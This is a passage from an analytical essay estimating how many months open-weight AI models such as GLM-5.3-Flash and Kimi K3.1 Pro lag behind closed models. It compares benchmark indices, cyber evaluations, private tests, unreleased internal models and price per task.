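| equal to Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 90 days |
| slightly below Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 125 days |
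| no better than GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 174 days |

The release dates of the two GPT models come from Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 is in the third row because it scored within a point of Opus 4.8 in June. The last row relies on yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on the same index and put the open model 3.4 months behind.

The estimated lag would grow by 35 days if a harder test put GLM-5.3-Flash one point below Opus 4.8, but shrink by 12 days if it put the model one point above. The tie roughly held on the harder September index, but other tests produce very different estimates. In Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.3-Flash scored below GLM-5.2, so its lag would be at least as long as the one in the last row if the index's match with GPT-5.4 also held on that test. On LiveCodeBench, GLM-5.3-Flash scored below GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI released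 on 7 August 2025, so its lag there is more than a year.

The lag also grows over time, even if the model doesn't change. A customer who chose GLM-5.3-Flash on 3 December because it matched Opus 4.8 was getting what a closed model had first offered 189 days earlier.

### The best open model against the best closed one

The score gap between the leading open and closed models has varied widely since August. When GLM-5.3-Flash came out, Opus 5 led GLM-5.3 by three points, 63 to 60. That figure depends on counting GLM-5.3 as open at the time, although Zhipu had delayed releasing its weights.

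In September and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released stronger models, and the gap widened to 12 points. On 23 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis forecast that the gap would shrink to three points once Moonshot released the weights (quoted in 佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*).

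By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index, so new models and harder tests both contributed to the gap. These gaps come from three versions of the index and aren't precisely comparable, but they show how much the measured gap can depend on the week in which it is measured.

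In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) avoided the problem of changing versions by using the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale for comparing models over time. For each open model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, and Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. It had already been almost six months behind when Amazon released its weights two days earlier.

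Raschka's results don't clearly show that open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag, at 64 days, but that is only a week shorter than Llama's.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 55, compared with 51 for Opus 5 on a closely related version of the index. It therefore passed Opus 5 within three to four months of that model's release, about as long as GLM-5.3-Flash took to match Opus 4.8. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 13 to 20 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash.

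The quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro raised doubts about whether open developers could keep up. Critics suspected that Chinese companies depended on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) and that Anthropic's new defences against it had slowed them down. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after those defences were in place. But a single model can't settle the matter, especially one that builds on an earlier base. If distillation matters a great deal, open models could fall further behind whenever closed developers find better ways to block it.

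### Why many estimates agree on a few months

On 29 May, Epoch AI published the most careful general estimate of the gap, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

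The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at its release by the stricter rule, but under the looser rule the two could count as level, since both scores have margins of error of several points.

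The score gap offers another way to calculate the lag. It averaged eight points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of seven to eleven. Epoch AI has also found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. The lag in months is then

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7

so the same index gives four, six or seven months, depending on the definition.

The best closed models have since improved faster than that trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in April, scored 159, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This improvement is about twice the usual pace, so a gap of eight points would now correspond to fewer months than it did in May.

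Epoch AI estimates a longer gap in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a security version of the index, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

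The lag is longer partly because it was measured in mid-October, two months after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. By then, GPT-5.4 was about seven months old and GPT-5.5 about six. At the announcement, the lag would have been four to five months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the same kind of ability on simulated computer networks. In July it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the lag has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest one.

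Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each period. In the period of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the period of coding agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time has halved with each period, although there have been only three periods and they chose the starting models themselves. Closed developers may also have released a newer model by the time an open model catches up. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

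Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, gave a similar figure after Kimi K3's announcement. He estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that open models lag closed ones by three to five months, down from a much-debated six to nine.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | general ability, average from January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
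| Interconnects | July | overall judgement | 3–5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August | time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | October | computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | general ability of the best open model | 3 months |
| AISI | July, reviewed in December | attacks on simulated networks | 4–7 months |

The six estimates agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Raschka and yaroslavvb both rely on Artificial Analysis, and Cloutier and colleagues took some of their scores from it. Most of the estimates also use many of the same public benchmarks, so an error in those would affect them all.

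### Models the laboratories have not released

All these estimates date a closed model from its release, but a company may have finished it months earlier. Lambert argues in his essay *GLM-5.3* that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Zhipu and Moonshot. American companies tend to spend months testing models before release, and he thinks Chinese developers use that time to catch up on benchmarks.

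Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of the delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it. OpenAI's delay for GPT-4 was 218 days. Anthropic's delay for Fable 5 was about 114 days, if it finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February, as they assume. GLM-5.3-Flash came out 90 days after Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had the same delay as Fable 5, Anthropic had a model of that level about 204 days before GLM-5.3-Flash came out.

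Zhipu's model needs the same correction, because GLM-5.3-Flash was already running as Ox Alpha six days before its release and must have finished training some time before that. Neither company has published the dates needed for a fair calculation. Cloutier and colleagues also point out that long delays are not new, so the delays can't easily explain why open models now catch up faster.

Measuring the gap by release date is right for customers, because they can't buy unreleased models. But for a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are, estimates based on released models are probably too low. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own four-month figure, since some of the strongest closed models never receive enough public testing to get a score.

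### Do public tests flatter open models?

Lambert accepts that open developers are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but he thinks closed models are "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores, as quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. If he is right, an open model that ties a closed one on an index will tend to do worse on unfamiliar work.

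A plausible reason for this is that a company with a smaller budget and fewer customers has more to gain from training its models for public benchmarks. Closed developers also have more feedback from paying users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that they could train their models directly on this feedback and gain an advantage that open models would struggle to match.

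Around the spring of 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, to estimate how far open models lag behind. They divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

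At the midpoint of each range, the private lag is 1.8 times the public one. If the same ratio held for GLM-5.3-Flash, its 90-day lag would become about 160 days, putting it level with a closed model from mid-March, shortly after GPT-5.4. This estimate is only illustrative because the ratio is an average over many models and kinds of work.

Practical experience also favors closed models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute part of this preference to Anthropic's better products around the model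 rather than to the model itself.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.8 on the security test CyberGym. But CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found GLM-5.2 less capable in security than Opus 4.8, although it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in that field at its release.

There are good reasons to doubt that the lag on private benchmarks is the true one. Some evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep test tasks secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The public and private benchmarks also measure different things. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the reasoning category had the largest lag, and all its tests were private. Some of the difference between the public and private lags may therefore reflect weaker reasoning rather than training on public tasks. Closed models may also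 have had an advantage on some private tests, because OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark.

Zhipu's models have also done better on private tasks than this argument implies, as GLM-5.3 did on AutomationBench and GLM-5.3-Flash did on the September index. So far, GLM-5.3-Flash's scores have fallen more from the different harness and time limits in Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 than from a switch from public to private tasks.

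That evidence covers mainly office work and short coding tasks. On long projects, the unconfirmed FrontierSWE figures put GLM-5.3-Flash at less than a third of the leader's score. The lag may also be larger on unusual work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on its test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lambert's view is therefore well supported for open models in general, but the size of the effect for GLM-5.3-Flash is still unknown.

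### Price and access

Some buyers may not care about the remaining gap. If GLM-5.3-Flash can already update a customer database correctly, a model that scores higher on physics problems won't do that job any better. Lambert expects open models to spread most in repetitive automation, and thinks their long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability. GLM-5.3-Flash suits that kind of automation, since AutomationBench was one of its best tests.

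This market already appears to be large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

The price of a given level of performance is falling quickly in any case, which gives a way to judge Zhipu's price. Epoch AI estimates that it falls 13-fold each year. Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much per task as GLM-5.3-Flash on the summer versions of Artificial Analysis's index. At the average rate, a 20-fold fall takes

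ln 20 / ln 13 ≈ 1.17 years

or 14 months, and GLM-5.3-Flash arrived after three. Opus 4.8 was unusually expensive for its score, so GPT-5.5 is a fairer starting point. It cost 11 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, a difference that would take about 11 months at the same rate. GLM-5.3-Flash came out four months after GPT-5.5. By either comparison, the price is more remarkable than the 90-day lag, which is ordinary for a strong open model.

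Open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. On the September index, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna cost less per task than GLM-5.3-Flash and scored four points lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, costs half as much as Opus 5.5, a much smaller saving than Zhipu offers. Much of GLM-5.3-Flash's low price comes from its small number of active parameters, and a developer of closed models could build one the same way.

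A few points can also be worth more than the saving. Suppose a closed model costs $4.08 per task and an open one $0.25, as Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash did in the autumn, and each failure takes $50 of a programmer's time to repair. The closed model saves money if its success rate is higher by more than

(4.08 − 0.25) / 50 ≈ 0.077

or about eight percentage points. If a failure costs only $5, because a program can detect it and try again, no realistic difference in ability would justify the higher price. This may be why Interconnects describes a market in which many people, Lambert included, still pay for the best closed model while simpler jobs move to cheap open ones. The closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the open models never quite finish catching up.

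Some customers care about access to a model's weights regardless of its benchmark scores. A hospital or bank can run GLM-5.3-Flash on its own machines without sending records to another company, adapt the model to its work, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

The same freedom creates security risks. AISI warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it after release. Defenders can therefore use the lag between closed and open models to prepare for what anyone will soon be able to run without restrictions, and they have less time to do so as the lag shrinks.
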